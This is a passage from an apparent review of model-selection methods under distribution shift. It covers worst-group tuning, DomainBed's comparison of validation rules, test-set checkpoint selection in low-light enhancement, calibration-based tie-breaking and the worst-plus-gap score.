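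*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) compares tuning by total loss with tuning by worst-group loss on simulated data designed to make the two criteria conflict. The smallest group overlaps with a larger one, and a correction that helps the larger group reduces total loss but can increase the smallest group's loss. The paper applies both criteria to several methods that train one predictor to do well in many overlapping groups, with 20 runs at each of two sample sizes.

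With 26,000 training points per run, tuning by worst-group loss gave a lower worst-group loss but a higher total loss than tuning by total loss. The trade-off was worse for Sleeping Expert, a method that makes random choices when it predicts, where worst-group tuning raised the total loss substantially and lowered the worst-group loss only slightly.

With 260 points, tuning by worst-group loss became unreliable and could give Sleeping Expert a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss did. Zhang and colleagues advise developers with enough validation data to tune for the measure they care about, and those with little data to consider total loss, which is often more reliable. The experiment does not show where between 260 and 26,000 points worst-group tuning becomes reliable. The smaller samples also produced noisier predictors, so validation noise may explain only part of the difference.

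### Averaging the three worst groups

A compromise is to select by the average of the few lowest group scores. Mussard and colleagues tested this on images they had redrawn in different visual styles. They used K classes and K styles, giving K² groups, and made each class appear mostly in one style in the training data. Before training, they cut every group to the size of the smallest. They then chose hyperparameters by overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy or the average accuracy of the three worst groups, and compared the results by worst-group test accuracy. The figures below are for K = 8 (64 groups), and each is a mean over 50 runs, with five seeds for each of ten selections of classes and styles.

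| Images | Selected by overall accuracy | Selected by worst group | Selected by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19.8 | 21.5 | **22.7** |
| Birds | 85.3 | 84.2 | **94.2** |
| Dogs | 31.2 | **34.9** | 34.3 |
| Plants | 64.3 | 59.5 | **66.9** |
| Aerial scenes | 56.9 | 55.5 | **59.1** |
| Textures | 5.4 | 4.3 | **6.6** |

Averaging three groups beat worst-group selection on five of the six datasets, with dogs as the exception. Only the gains for birds and plants are large compared with their standard errors, and the results for aircraft and dogs are close to ties. Selecting by overall accuracy also beat worst-group selection on four datasets, even though the models were tested on worst-group accuracy. These results fit the advice from the small-sample simulations.

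With 16 groups, the advantage disappeared. The three-group average did better than worst-group selection on three datasets and worse on the other three. With four groups, this average is almost the same as overall accuracy.

Mussard and colleagues suggest another reason for the gains with many groups. Their search used Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new setting based on earlier scores. On hard datasets the worst-group score was often at or near zero, so it gave the search little information for picking the next setting. Random search does not use earlier scores to pick settings, so it might gain less from the average.

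Averaging the three worst groups can mask one very low score. A candidate that scores 60%, 80% and 80% on its three worst groups averages 73.3%, so it would be selected over a candidate that scores 72% on all three. If the 60% is not just sampling noise, the selected model's worst group is 12 points worse than the other candidate's.

### What the other remedies give up

Larger validation groups reduce the noise without changing what the developer is trying to measure, but they require many more examples. With 400 examples in each of 12 equal groups, the expected minimum is still 3.3 points too low, and reducing the bias to one point takes about 4,250 examples per group. The rarest group may not have that many. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs, but its smallest group has only 1,749 across the training, validation and test sets. Moving examples to validation also leaves fewer for training,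 where examples from a rare group may be most needed.

When groups differ in size, a developer can compute a lower confidence limit for each group's accuracy and score each model by its lowest limit. A group of 25 examples with 84% accuracy has a 95% lower limit of about 72%, while a group of 400 with 78% accuracy has one of about 75%. The model's score is then the smaller group's limit, although that group's measured accuracy is higher. This guards against trusting a lucky result, but the smallest group can determine which model is chosen simply because it is small. If all groups are the same size and the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, every score drops by the same amount and the ranking does not change.

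The bounds may be more useful for recognising ties. Liu and colleagues kept every checkpoint within half a point of the best source score. Among these near-ties, the average rank correlation between source and target accuracy was −0.05, 0.14 and 0.07 on three benchmarks, so the source ranking barely predicted which checkpoint would do better on the target. Distribution shift as well as sampling noise could explain these weak correlations. A developer selecting by worst group could likewise keep all candidates with scores too close to separate, and choose among them by the mean. However, this may reject a candidate with a small but real advantage in its worst group.

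Averaging over training seeds reduces a different source of noise, the random starting point and data order of each run, which reversed some comparisons in Zaveri's study. Using five seeds raises the number of training runs from 20 to 100, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative validation set, because every network is scored on the same examples. Averaging each group's scores across seeds before taking the minimum can also overstate how well a single network does on its worst group. Suppose a network trained with one seed scores 70% and 90% on two groups, and a network trained with another scores 90% and 70%. Averaging by group first gives a minimum of 80%, but each network scores 70% on its worst group. The average of the two minima, 70%, is the relevant figure for a developer who will use a single network, although it keeps the downward bias of each minimum.

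Repeating the split between training and validation data reduces both kinds of noise. Cawley and Talbot tuned one classifier on repeated random splits, holding out a tenth of the data for validation each time. With five splits or fewer, it did poorly against two other classifiers, but with more splits all three performed about equally well. Every split requires new training runs, and the same few examples from a rare group reappear across splits, so each new score adds less information than an independent one would.

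## Benchmark comparisons of in-distribution, held-out-domain and test-domain validation

Researchers used to choose hyperparameters in different ways when they proposed training methods for unseen domains, and some did not report how. Readers could not tell whether a new method was better or had been tuned on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such methods under identical conditions. They ran every comparison under three selection rules, so their study is also a large comparison of the rules.

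### DomainBed's datasets and procedure

DomainBed contains seven image-classification datasets, each divided into domains. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Office-Home, with 65 classes, and DomainNet, with 345, also vary the style of the pictures. VLCS combines four older collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has photographs of wild animals from four camera sites. The other two datasets modify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST rotates the digits by six angles from 0 to 75 degrees, and Colored MNIST gives them a colour linked to the label.

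Each domain is the target once, with the others as sources. For every algorithm and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and applied each selection rule to them. They kept 20% of each domain's images for selection and used the rest for training in the source domains and final testing in the target. Test-domain validation selects a setting on one part of the target and reports accuracy on the other, so a score that is high by chance on the selection images does not inflate the result.

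They repeated the entire study three times with new settings, data splits and starting weights. The standard errors therefore include luck in the hyperparameter search, which many earlier papers had ignored. The first version covered nine algorithms and took 45,900 training runs. These are its target accuracies for ERM, averaged over the domains of each dataset:

| Dataset | In-distribution | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
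|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| **Mean of all seven** | **67.0** | **63.8** | **68.9** |
| **Mean without Colored MNIST** | **69.5** | **68.7** | **70.7** |

In-distribution validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.2 points, but most of that lead comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. Without it, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points, and PACS accounts for about half of what remains. On four of the other datasets, the two methods differ by at most 0.6 points.

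The advantage of test-domain validation varies just as much across datasets. It was 6.5 points on Colored MNIST, 5.5 on Terra Incognita and 1.4 on PACS, but at most 0.4 on any other dataset. Test-domain validation did slightly worse than in-distribution validation on Office-Home, which is possible because it could consider only the last checkpoint of each run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take the overall lead as a sign that better source-only selection rules may exist. They also caution that their results do not show that in-distribution validation is the right way to tune hyperparameters.

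### Why leave-one-domain-out validation fails on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST has the same structure as the artificial signals from *WOODS*. The digit's shape is the stable feature and predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every domain, while its colour is the shortcut, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 10% in the three domains. When the third domain is the target, both source-only rules select a model that relies on the shortcut, as they did with the signals, and ERM scores 10.0%.

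The rules differ when the first domain is the target. The sources are then the second and third domains, and the colour matches the label in about 45% of their pooled examples. Because colour barely predicts the label in this pool, a network trained on both domains learns the shapes, and in-distribution validation favours the settings with which it learns them best. ERM scored 72.7% on this target.

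Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on one of the two source domains at a time and validates on the other. In the second domain, colour is more reliable than shape, so a network trained there learns to use colour and gets only about 10% right on the third domain. A network trained on the third domain learns the reverse colour rule and gets about 20% right on the second. The mean of the two scores is 15%. A checkpoint from the very start of training, which has learned nothing, scores about 50% on both domains, so this method ranks it above the trained networks.

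The results fit this account. In the 2021 version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 50.0% and 50.1% accuracy for ERM on the first two domains after leave-one-domain-out selection, about what guessing would achieve with two classes. In the first version, the figures were 46.0% and 46.6%.

Choosing a model that performs at chance is a real failure, but a developer would probably notice it, because the winning validation score would also be about 50%. The failure also depends on having only two sources with opposite shortcuts. For most practical purposes, the six other datasets are a better guide to how the two rules compare.

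### What the later version changes

The 2021 version covers fourteen algorithms and includes new runs of the earlier ones. ERM averaged 66.6% with in-distribution validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.7% with test-domain validation, all close to the first version's results. Without Colored MNIST, the averages are 69.1%, 67.6% and 70.5%. The gap between the two source-only rules, in-distribution and leave-one-domain-out validation, is then 1.5 points, almost twice as large as in the first version.

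One camera site in Terra Incognita accounts for much of the increase. ERM scored 49.8% there with in-distribution validation and 34.4% with leave-one-domain-out validation, with standard errors of 4.4 and 5.6 points. The site contributes more than 0.6 points to the 1.5-point gap, up from about 0.1 in the first version.

The direction of the gap is more consistent than its size. When Colored MNIST is excluded, in-distribution validation has the higher average for thirteen of the fourteen algorithms, and the mean gap is 1.3 points. The exception is group DRO, where the two rules differ by less than 0.1 points. The fourteen comparisons are not independent because they use the same datasets, but they make it unlikely that the result is specific to ERM.

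Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated the PACS experiment for ERM with 100 settings instead of 20:

| Settings tried | In-distribution | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| 100 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 |

Searching more settings improved the models selected by test-domain validation but not those selected by in-distribution validation, and the gap between the two methods grew from 1.2 to 2.8 points. A wider search can therefore add good candidates without helping a developer who cannot identify them. The gap between in-distribution and held-out-domain validation fell from 2.5 to 0.8 points, so part of the original gap on PACS was probably noise.

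The choice of network mattered more than any of these differences. With in-distribution validation, replacing ResNet-18, a common image network, with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3% on the five datasets not based on MNIST. Switching to test-domain validation would have added another 1.7 points. A developer with limited computing time may gain more from adding a stronger network to the candidates than from using a selection rule that needs more computation.

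### Leave-one-domain-out models train on fewer domains

DomainBed does not isolate the effect of scoring on an unseen domain, because leave-one-domain-out validation also changes the training data. With three source domains, it scores networks trained on only two, and the settings it selects may not suit the final model, which is trained on all three. For example, the smaller and less varied training set may need a stronger penalty on large weights, which could make the final model less accurate.

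If this matters, the gap between the rules should shrink as the number of source domains grows, because leaving one out then removes a smaller share of the data. DomainBed's results for ERM follow that pattern:

| Source domains | Datasets | Gap in the first version | Gap in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Colored MNIST | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| 3 | VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita | 1.1 | 2.1 |
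| 5 | Rotated MNIST, DomainNet | 0.2 | 0.3 |

This is weak evidence because the datasets differ in other ways. Almost any setting does well on Rotated MNIST, and DomainNet has more than 580,000 images, so losing a fifth of its source data may do little harm. A cleaner test would also use in-distribution validation to choose among the networks trained on fewer domains, then retrain with the chosen settings, so that the change in training data is the same for both rules.

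Liu and colleagues made a narrower comparison, keeping the hyperparameters fixed and using each rule only to choose when to stop training. For leave-one-domain-out validation, they trained networks that each omitted one source domain, found the training step with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains, and took the checkpoint from that step of a run on all three sources. The experiment covered ERM and VREx, a method that penalises differences in loss between domains. Each row below is a mean over 36 runs.

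| Algorithm and dataset | Accuracy, in-distribution | Accuracy, leave-one-domain-out | Calibration error, in-distribution | Calibration error, leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Office-Home | 65.8 | 65.8 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| ERM, Terra Incognita | 46.2 | 46.2 | 32.3 | 28.6 |
| VREx, Office-Home | 57.6 | 57.2 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| VREx, Terra Incognita | 40.5 | 39.9 | 26.2 | 22.4 |

The selection rules were almost equal on accuracy, but leave-one-domain-out validation chose models with lower calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points. Validating on held-out images from the source domains does little to reveal whether a model will be overconfident on other domains, whereas validating on a left-out domain seems to help. Developers whose users act on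 the model's confidence may therefore have a reason to do the extra runs even if accuracy does not improve.

### A fixed validation domain avoids the repeated training

A separate shifted validation set, as in *WILDS* and *OoD-Bench*, avoids repeated training and a change in the number of training domains, because the scores apply to the same networks the developer can deploy.

Holding out a domain for validation means the final model never learns from it. This matters little with hundreds of cameras, but with three hospitals it excludes a third of the sources. The developer could retrain on all three hospitals with the winning settings, but the validation scores would again come from models trained on fewer domains than the final one.

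The result can also depend heavily on which domain the developer sets aside. In the earlier example with three hospitals, validating on hospital 1 or 2 would select candidate A, and validating on hospital 3 would select candidate B. Candidate C would never be selected, although it had the highest mean. Averaging over several validation domains reduces this dependence, so a fixed split suits datasets with many domains.

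A validation domain is also less useful if it differs from the source domains in a different way than the target does. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses datasets whose domains are styles, locations or backgrounds. A validation set drawn from one kind of change may reveal little about another. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (Lewis, Picard and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small benchmark with red and blue digits for training, purple digits for validation and green digits for testing. Purple is a mixture of the training colours but green is not, so success on purple digits is limited evidence of success on green ones. For every method tested, many hyperparameter settings had higher accuracy than the ones the selection criterion chose.

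Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention tuning the settings on all the domains of a different dataset. This avoids holding out any of the actual problem's domains for validation, but the settings transfer only if the two datasets are closely related.

### Test-domain validation can make a method look much better

Validating on target data can also greatly inflate a result on Colored MNIST. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. In DomainBed's first version, it scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST with in-distribution validation and 70.2% with test-domain validation. Almost the entire difference came from the domain where the correlation between colour and label reverses, where accuracy rose from 10.1% to 65.2%. Accuracy in the other two domains changed by less than a point.

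| Method on Colored MNIST | In-distribution | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 |

Tuning IRM on the target and ERM on the sources would give IRM an advantage of 18.2 points. The advantage falls to 11.7 points if both are tuned on the target, and IRM is 0.2 points behind if both are tuned on the sources. The 11.7-point advantage shows that IRM can produce a model that largely ignores colour, but a developer without target labels could not have found that model with either of DomainBed's source-only selection rules.

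The effect was large enough to change the overall ranking. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM was one point behind ERM with in-distribution validation and 0.3 points ahead with test-domain validation. In the later version, IRM trailed ERM overall under both rules, although it still led by 9.9 points on Colored MNIST with test-domain validation.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommended that every new training method come with its own selection rule, since a developer cannot use the method without one. They also recommended that researchers who use test-domain validation say so clearly, limit their access to the target, and avoid comparing their results with baselines tuned without that access. They tried limiting the number of target images instead of the number of evaluations, but the results varied too much between repetitions.

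### Target information can enter in other ways

The target domain can influence model selection even when the selection rule uses only source data. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers often narrow the range of hyperparameters to save computing time. If they use earlier results on the target to choose that range, even in-distribution validation will select from candidates that already suit the target.

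Yu and colleagues also measured how much test-domain validation improves accuracy when one choice of settings has to serve several targets. DomainBed lets a researcher pick different settings for each target, but a developer preparing one model for many unknown places cannot do this. They used two sets of three domains from DomainNet and two from NICO++, a dataset of objects against different backgrounds. They defined the leak as the gain in average accuracy from using test-domain validation instead of in-distribution validation.

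| Test domains | Leak with one test domain per choice | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Using three test domains per choice reduced the leak by 35% to 79% but did not remove it. The leak shrank because settings that happen to suit one target often do not suit the others. In most cases it was already small, much smaller than the gains on Colored MNIST or Terra Incognita, so its importance varies greatly between datasets.

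Pretraining can also contribute to accuracy on the test domain. Most DomainBed experiments start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To measure this contribution, Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave a higher average accuracy, 67.9% against 65.5%. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, it reached only 45.9%, against 77.1% for training the whole network.

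Yu and colleagues conclude that, for targets of ordinary photographs, much of the accuracy comes from pretraining rather than from the source domains. They recommend starting from networks pretrained without labels. With one such ResNet-50, training only the last layer gave 43.4% accuracy on Office-Home and training the whole network gave 57.3%, so the source data again made a clear difference.

This is a problem for researchers comparing training methods, but less so for developers, who can use pretrained networks whenever they help. It also means that some DomainBed targets are more familiar to the models than they seem. If all 20 candidates handle a target well because they share a starting point, the choice between them matters little, and the benchmark may understate how much it would matter on a less familiar target.

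### Selecting checkpoints on the test set in low-light photography

*What Does LOL Measure?* (Srinivasan, 2026) measures the effect of test-set selection in low-light enhancement, the task of turning a dark photograph into a well-lit one. Test-set selection is common in this field, and the public training configurations of three leading methods keep the checkpoint that scores best on the test set. Benchmarks score the enhanced image, in decibels, by its similarity to a reference photograph of the same scene. A gain of 2 decibels on an image means its average squared error has fallen by 37%.

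Srinivasan trained a small network from scratch five times, set aside 50 training pairs for validation, and scored the network on both the validation and test sets every 1,000 steps. Three runs used LOL-v1, which has 15 test pairs, and two used LOLv2-Real, which has 100.

| Benchmark | Step chosen on validation data | Step chosen on test data | Gain from choosing on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOL-v1 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0.12 dB |
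| LOL-v1 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 0.08 dB |
| LOL-v1 | 11,000 | 8,000 | 0.16 dB |
| LOLv2-Real | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.92 dB |
| LOLv2-Real | 11,000 | 2,000 | 2.03 dB |

The gains from selecting on the test set were much larger on LOLv2-Real than on the benchmark with only 15 test pairs, where sampling noise should have had a larger effect. This suggests that noise was not the main cause. In LOLv2-Real, the reference photographs in the test set are 14% darker than those in the training set. After 2,000 steps the network had not yet learned to brighten its images fully, which happened to improve its score against the darker references. On validation data, the same checkpoint scored about 3 decibels below the best one. Selecting on the test set therefore favoured an undertrained network because of a brightness difference between the benchmark's training and test sets.

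A similar mismatch affects published rankings. The test script for one leading method, HVI-CIDNet, multiplies brightness by 0.80 on LOLv2-Real. In Srinivasan's search, 0.80 is the best value for the test images, while 1.02 is best for the training images. Without the adjustment, the method's score falls from 23.89 to 20.56 decibels, and another method takes first place. Srinivasan does not know how the value was chosen. The checkpoint experiment covers only one kind of network, so it shows how the inflation arises but not how common it is.

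### Adding domain discrepancy to source accuracy

Test-domain validation often finds a better candidate than in-distribution validation. No source-only rule can close that gap for every target, but one that uses more information than source accuracy might close some of it. According to Liu and colleagues, the method of Lyu and colleagues (2023) first removes candidates with a high validation loss, then ranks the rest by a combination of classification error and domain discrepancy, which is how far apart the source domains lie in the candidate's features.

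The bound by Ben-David and colleagues suggests why this might help. Its divergence term is the same for every candidate in a fixed class of models, but it can differ between candidates that each compute their own features. A network whose features are similar across three known hospitals may be less likely to produce unfamiliar features at a fourth.

Similar features across domains do not guarantee similar accuracy, because their relation to the label may still change. If the two classes in Colored MNIST are equally common, about half of the digits in every domain are red and half are blue. A network that uses only colour would show almost no discrepancy between domains, although its accuracy in the third domain is 10%. A discrepancy measure that compares features separately for each class could detect the change if the third domain were one of the sources, but not if the sources were only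 the first two, because each colour is associated with the same class in both.

DomainBed provides some indirect evidence, because several of its training methods try to make features more alike across domains. The best of them in the later version, CORAL, averaged 67.5% with in-distribution validation, against 66.6% for ERM, while two others, DANN and MMD, did worse than ERM. These methods reduce discrepancy during training rather than use it to choose a model, but their results give little reason to expect a large gain from choosing models this way.

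### Ranking near-ties by calibration

Liu and colleagues use the quality of a model's probabilities as the second signal. Their rule builds on one by Wald and colleagues (2021), which selects the model with the lowest calibration error among those above an accuracy threshold. The version by Liu and colleagues chooses among the checkpoints of a single run:

1. Find the highest source validation accuracy and keep every checkpoint within half a point of it.
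2. For each remaining checkpoint, compute two errors on the source validation data. One is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The other is the calibration error, averaged over classes.
3. Rescale each error so that the best remaining checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
4. Select the checkpoint whose larger rescaled error is smallest.

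Suppose three checkpoints remain, with log-likelihood errors of 0.80, 0.85 and 1.00 and calibration errors of 5.0, 3.5 and 3.0. The rescaled pairs are (0, 1), (0.25, 0.25) and (1, 0), so the rule selects the second checkpoint, which is close to the best on both measures without being the best on either.

The first step is essential. When Liu and colleagues selected by calibration error alone on Office-Home, they ended up with the untrained network in about 95% of runs, with a target accuracy of around 2%. An untrained network has low calibration error because it gives each of the 65 classes a similar, low probability and is right about as often as that probability implies.

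The rule was developed on PACS and tested on 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita that covered five training methods. The table gives the mean change on the target relative to choosing the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy. Both calibration errors use squared gaps and are multiplied by 100.

| Measure on the target | Mean change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.50 |
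| Calibration error, all classes together | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| Calibration error, averaged over classes | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

The probabilities improved slightly on average. The first calibration error fell by about 4% of its original value and the negative log-likelihood by about 1%. The interval for accuracy includes zero, so the rule may have no effect on accuracy. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent although many share random seeds.

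Individual runs varied much more than these averages. Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the rule picked a different checkpoint from plain accuracy selection in 264. It lowered target accuracy in 118 of those, or about 45%, and by at least a point in 76. In the worst 5% of runs, the target loss was 3 points or more, even though the rule limits the loss in source accuracy to half a point.

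Temperature scaling, a simpler method, can achieve most of the benefit. It divides a network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on validation data, which changes the network's confidence but not its answers. After Liu and colleagues applied it to both sets of selected checkpoints, the calibration errors were nearly identical, and the checkpoints chosen by accuracy alone had slightly better negative log-likelihood. A developer who plans to recalibrate the model anyway has little reason to use the more complicated rule.

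A rule that scores checkpoints by their training objectives was also tested, but only for VREx. The version that filters by validation accuracy did about as well as plain accuracy selection. Another version was 7.4 points worse on Office-Home and 9.7 points worse on PACS. In these experiments, an additional signal was safest when used to break near-ties in source accuracy.

Averaging checkpoints gave higher accuracy than selecting a single one. Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of checkpoints from the part of each run where the source validation loss was low. Over 180 new runs on Office-Home, the averaged network reached 62.6% on the target, compared with 60.9% for the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy and 61.0% for the one chosen by the calibration rule. Its predicted probabilities were also better. The statistics stored in the network's normalisation layers no longer fit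 after averaging, and accuracy fell to 48.4% when Liu and colleagues did not recompute them from source data.

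## Experiments on scoring by the worst held-out domain

The leave-one-domain-out scores in DomainBed are averages, which can hide very poor performance on one domain. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that researchers use the average over held-out domains for most kinds of shift. They use the worst domain mainly when the proportions of known groups change, or in work on causal inference. Two studies tested selection rules that give more weight to the worst held-out domain or to differences between domains. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Hwang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found a large advantage over the average, while Zaveri found no reliable advantage over in-distribution validation.

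### The worst-plus-gap score

Hwang and colleagues score each candidate by its leave-one-domain-out errors on N source domains:

worst-plus-gap = worst error + (worst error − best error) / (N − 2)

The rule selects the candidate with the lowest score. The formula needs at least three domains. With three, it counts the full gap between the worst and best errors, and with twelve it counts a tenth of that gap. In the earlier hospital example, B scores 34 + 4 = 38, C scores 51 and A scores 80, so this rule and the minimum rule both select B.

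The gap term is meant to detect shortcuts. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) had already proposed a rule for the same purpose, which selects for high validation accuracy and features that vary little between source domains. Hwang and colleagues calculate their criterion from the errors alone.

An example with coloured digits illustrates the problem. In three source domains, the colour matches the label in 90%, 85% and 80% of cases, while the digit's shape matches it in 75% of cases in every domain. One model uses only colour and another uses only shape.

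| Model | Errors | Mean | Worst | Gap | Worst plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10, 15, 20 | **15** | **20** | 10 | 30 |
| Shape | 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | **0** | **25** |

If colour matches the label in only 10% of target cases, the colour model will be wrong 90% of the time. The mean and the worst error both still select it, as do Zaveri's two scores. An equal mix of mean and minimum accuracy gives 82.5 for colour and 75 for shape, and the mean minus the standard deviation gives 80.9 and 75. Worst-plus-gap selects the shape model. The gap alone would not be enough, because a model that guesses at random also has almost no gap.

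This success depends on the number of domains. If the developer adds a fourth domain where colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of cases, the worst and best errors stay the same, but the divisor rises from 1 to 2 and the two models tie at 25. With a fifth such domain, the colour model's score falls to 23.3 and it is selected. Reducing the gap's weight as domains are added makes sense if the domains are a random sample, since each new one inside the old range makes a much wider range less likely, but it does harm if all five come from the same narrow part of the population.

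Because of the gap, a candidate's score also improves when it does worse on its best domain. With three domains, errors of 5, 20 and 40 give a score of 75, while errors of 20, 20 and 40 give 60. The second candidate ranks higher, although it is 15 points worse on one domain and no better on the others.

### What the two theorems assume

Hwang and colleagues support the score with two theorems about a single fixed model, whose error ranges from a to b over a very large set of domains. The first theorem assumes that the errors on different domains are independent draws from a uniform distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ²,

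true worst error = ((N + 1)/N) × observed worst error + a remainder of order (b − a)/(Nδ)

The observed gap does not appear here, though Hwang and colleagues connect it to the b − a in the remainder. The formula also fails for a model with the same error in every domain, such as the shape model. That model's true worst error is 25%, but with three domains the formula gives 33.3% and a remainder of zero. The proof wrongly treats a/N as negligible next to (b − a)/N, which is false when a and b are close.

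The uniform assumption justifies a gap term, but with a slightly different weight. For N uniform draws, the expected distance from the observed worst error up to b is 1/(N − 1) of the expected gap, so an unbiased estimate of b adds the gap divided by N − 1 instead of N − 2. In the example with three colour domains, this gives the colour model a score of 25, the same as the shape model.

The second theorem drops the uniform distribution. It assumes instead that the observed worst error is within (b − a)/N of b, and the observed best error within (b − a)/N of a. The observed gap must then cover at least (N − 2)/N of the full range, so b − a is at most N/(N − 2) times the gap. Substituting this into the first half of the assumption gives

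true worst error ≤ observed worst error + gap / (N − 2)

The assumption that one of the held-out domains is nearly as bad as the worst domain anywhere already contains most of what the developer needs to know. The colour example violates it. If the colour model's error can range from 0% to 100%, the assumption requires at least one observed error of 66.7% or more, but the highest is 20%. The bound is then 30%, which is 70 points below the true worst error of 100%, although the score still selects the right model.

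If the errors are uniform, the score is at least as high as the true worst error 75% of the time with three domains. That probability falls towards 63% as N grows. Hwang and colleagues also have to assume that retraining on all the source domains does not make the worst case worse, and they list this assumption as a limitation.

### Fourteen algorithms on 101 colour settings

To test the score on data where they could measure the true worst case, Hwang and colleagues made 101 versions of the coloured digits, with the strength of the colour link running from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. Each experiment used 4 to 24 of these versions as source domains. The colour link ran in one direction in most of the sources and was reversed in the rest, in ratios of three, four or five to one.

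The candidates were the 14 training algorithms in DomainBed, each with its default hyperparameters. Hwang and colleagues scored every algorithm by leave-one-domain-out validation, then trained it on all the source domains and recorded its highest error on any of the 101 domains. They computed the rank correlation between the validation scores and these worst-case errors.

They repeated the test on tinted photographs of cats and dogs, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, to which they added a coloured line linked to the label. To test more natural shifts, they applied 15 kinds of image corruption to PACS and VLCS, which each have four original domains. Including the clean images, this gave 64 domains per dataset. In the 12 main runs, the source domains were one or two versions of each original domain. The table averages the rank correlations over source sets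 and seeds, and its results for the corrupted images cover only these 12 runs.

| Data | Worst plus gap | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Tinted cats and dogs | 0.46 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Corrupted PACS and VLCS | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Worst-plus-gap had a higher rank correlation than the mean in all 12 arrangements of the coloured digits and in all 12 main runs on corrupted PACS and VLCS. Its average advantage was 0.35 on the digits but only 0.06 on the corrupted images. The mean already ranked the algorithms fairly well when no artificial shortcut was present.

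A developer cares more about which algorithm comes first. On the coloured digits, selecting by worst-plus-gap found the algorithm with the lowest true worst-case error in 25 of 36 cases, while selecting by the mean found it in 9. When worst-plus-gap chose the wrong algorithm, the increase in worst-case error was close to zero, whereas choosing by the mean could raise it by about 70 points. On cats and dogs, the increase was 10.1 points for worst-plus-gap and 39.3 for the mean. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.1 and 3.0 points.

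On the coloured digits, group DRO was truly best in 28 of the 36 cases and VREx in the other eight. A developer who always used group DRO would therefore have been right more often than one who used the score, although nobody could have known that in advance. The experiment mostly shows that worst-plus-gap can separate these two suitable methods from the twelve others when the sources include reversed domains.

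The same data suggest one reason ERM does so well in benchmarks that report averages. On the coloured digits, ERM's mean error was almost as low as the best algorithm's, but its true worst-case error was much higher.

### The worst error and the gap tested separately

Hwang and colleagues also scored the algorithms by the worst error alone and by the gap alone. These are the rank correlations with the true worst case:

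| Data | Worst only | Gap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | **0.749** | 0.694 | 0.720 |
| Tinted cats and dogs | 0.556 | **0.662** | 0.641 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 0.454 | 0.460 | **0.632** |
| Mean | 0.586 | 0.605 | **0.664** |

The best argument for using the combined score is that it was never the weakest of the three. The evidence for adding the gap is still weak, because the worst error alone did slightly better on the coloured digits and the combined score was clearly better only on CIFAR-10. Hwang and colleagues did not report this comparison for corrupted PACS or VLCS, so it is unknown whether adding the gap helps there.

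Selecting only for stability across domains can produce a poor model. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, train networks with two sets of features, one meant to work in every domain and one specific to each. They select the settings that make the two sets closest to independent within each class, without considering accuracy. On the three domains of Colored MNIST, the selected models scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0%. These accuracies vary far less than ERM's 71.8%, 72.8% and 10.0%, but they are not much better than guessing. The same method reached 68.2%, 67.7% and 56.4% when models were selected using target labels, so the candidates included better models that the independence score did not identify.

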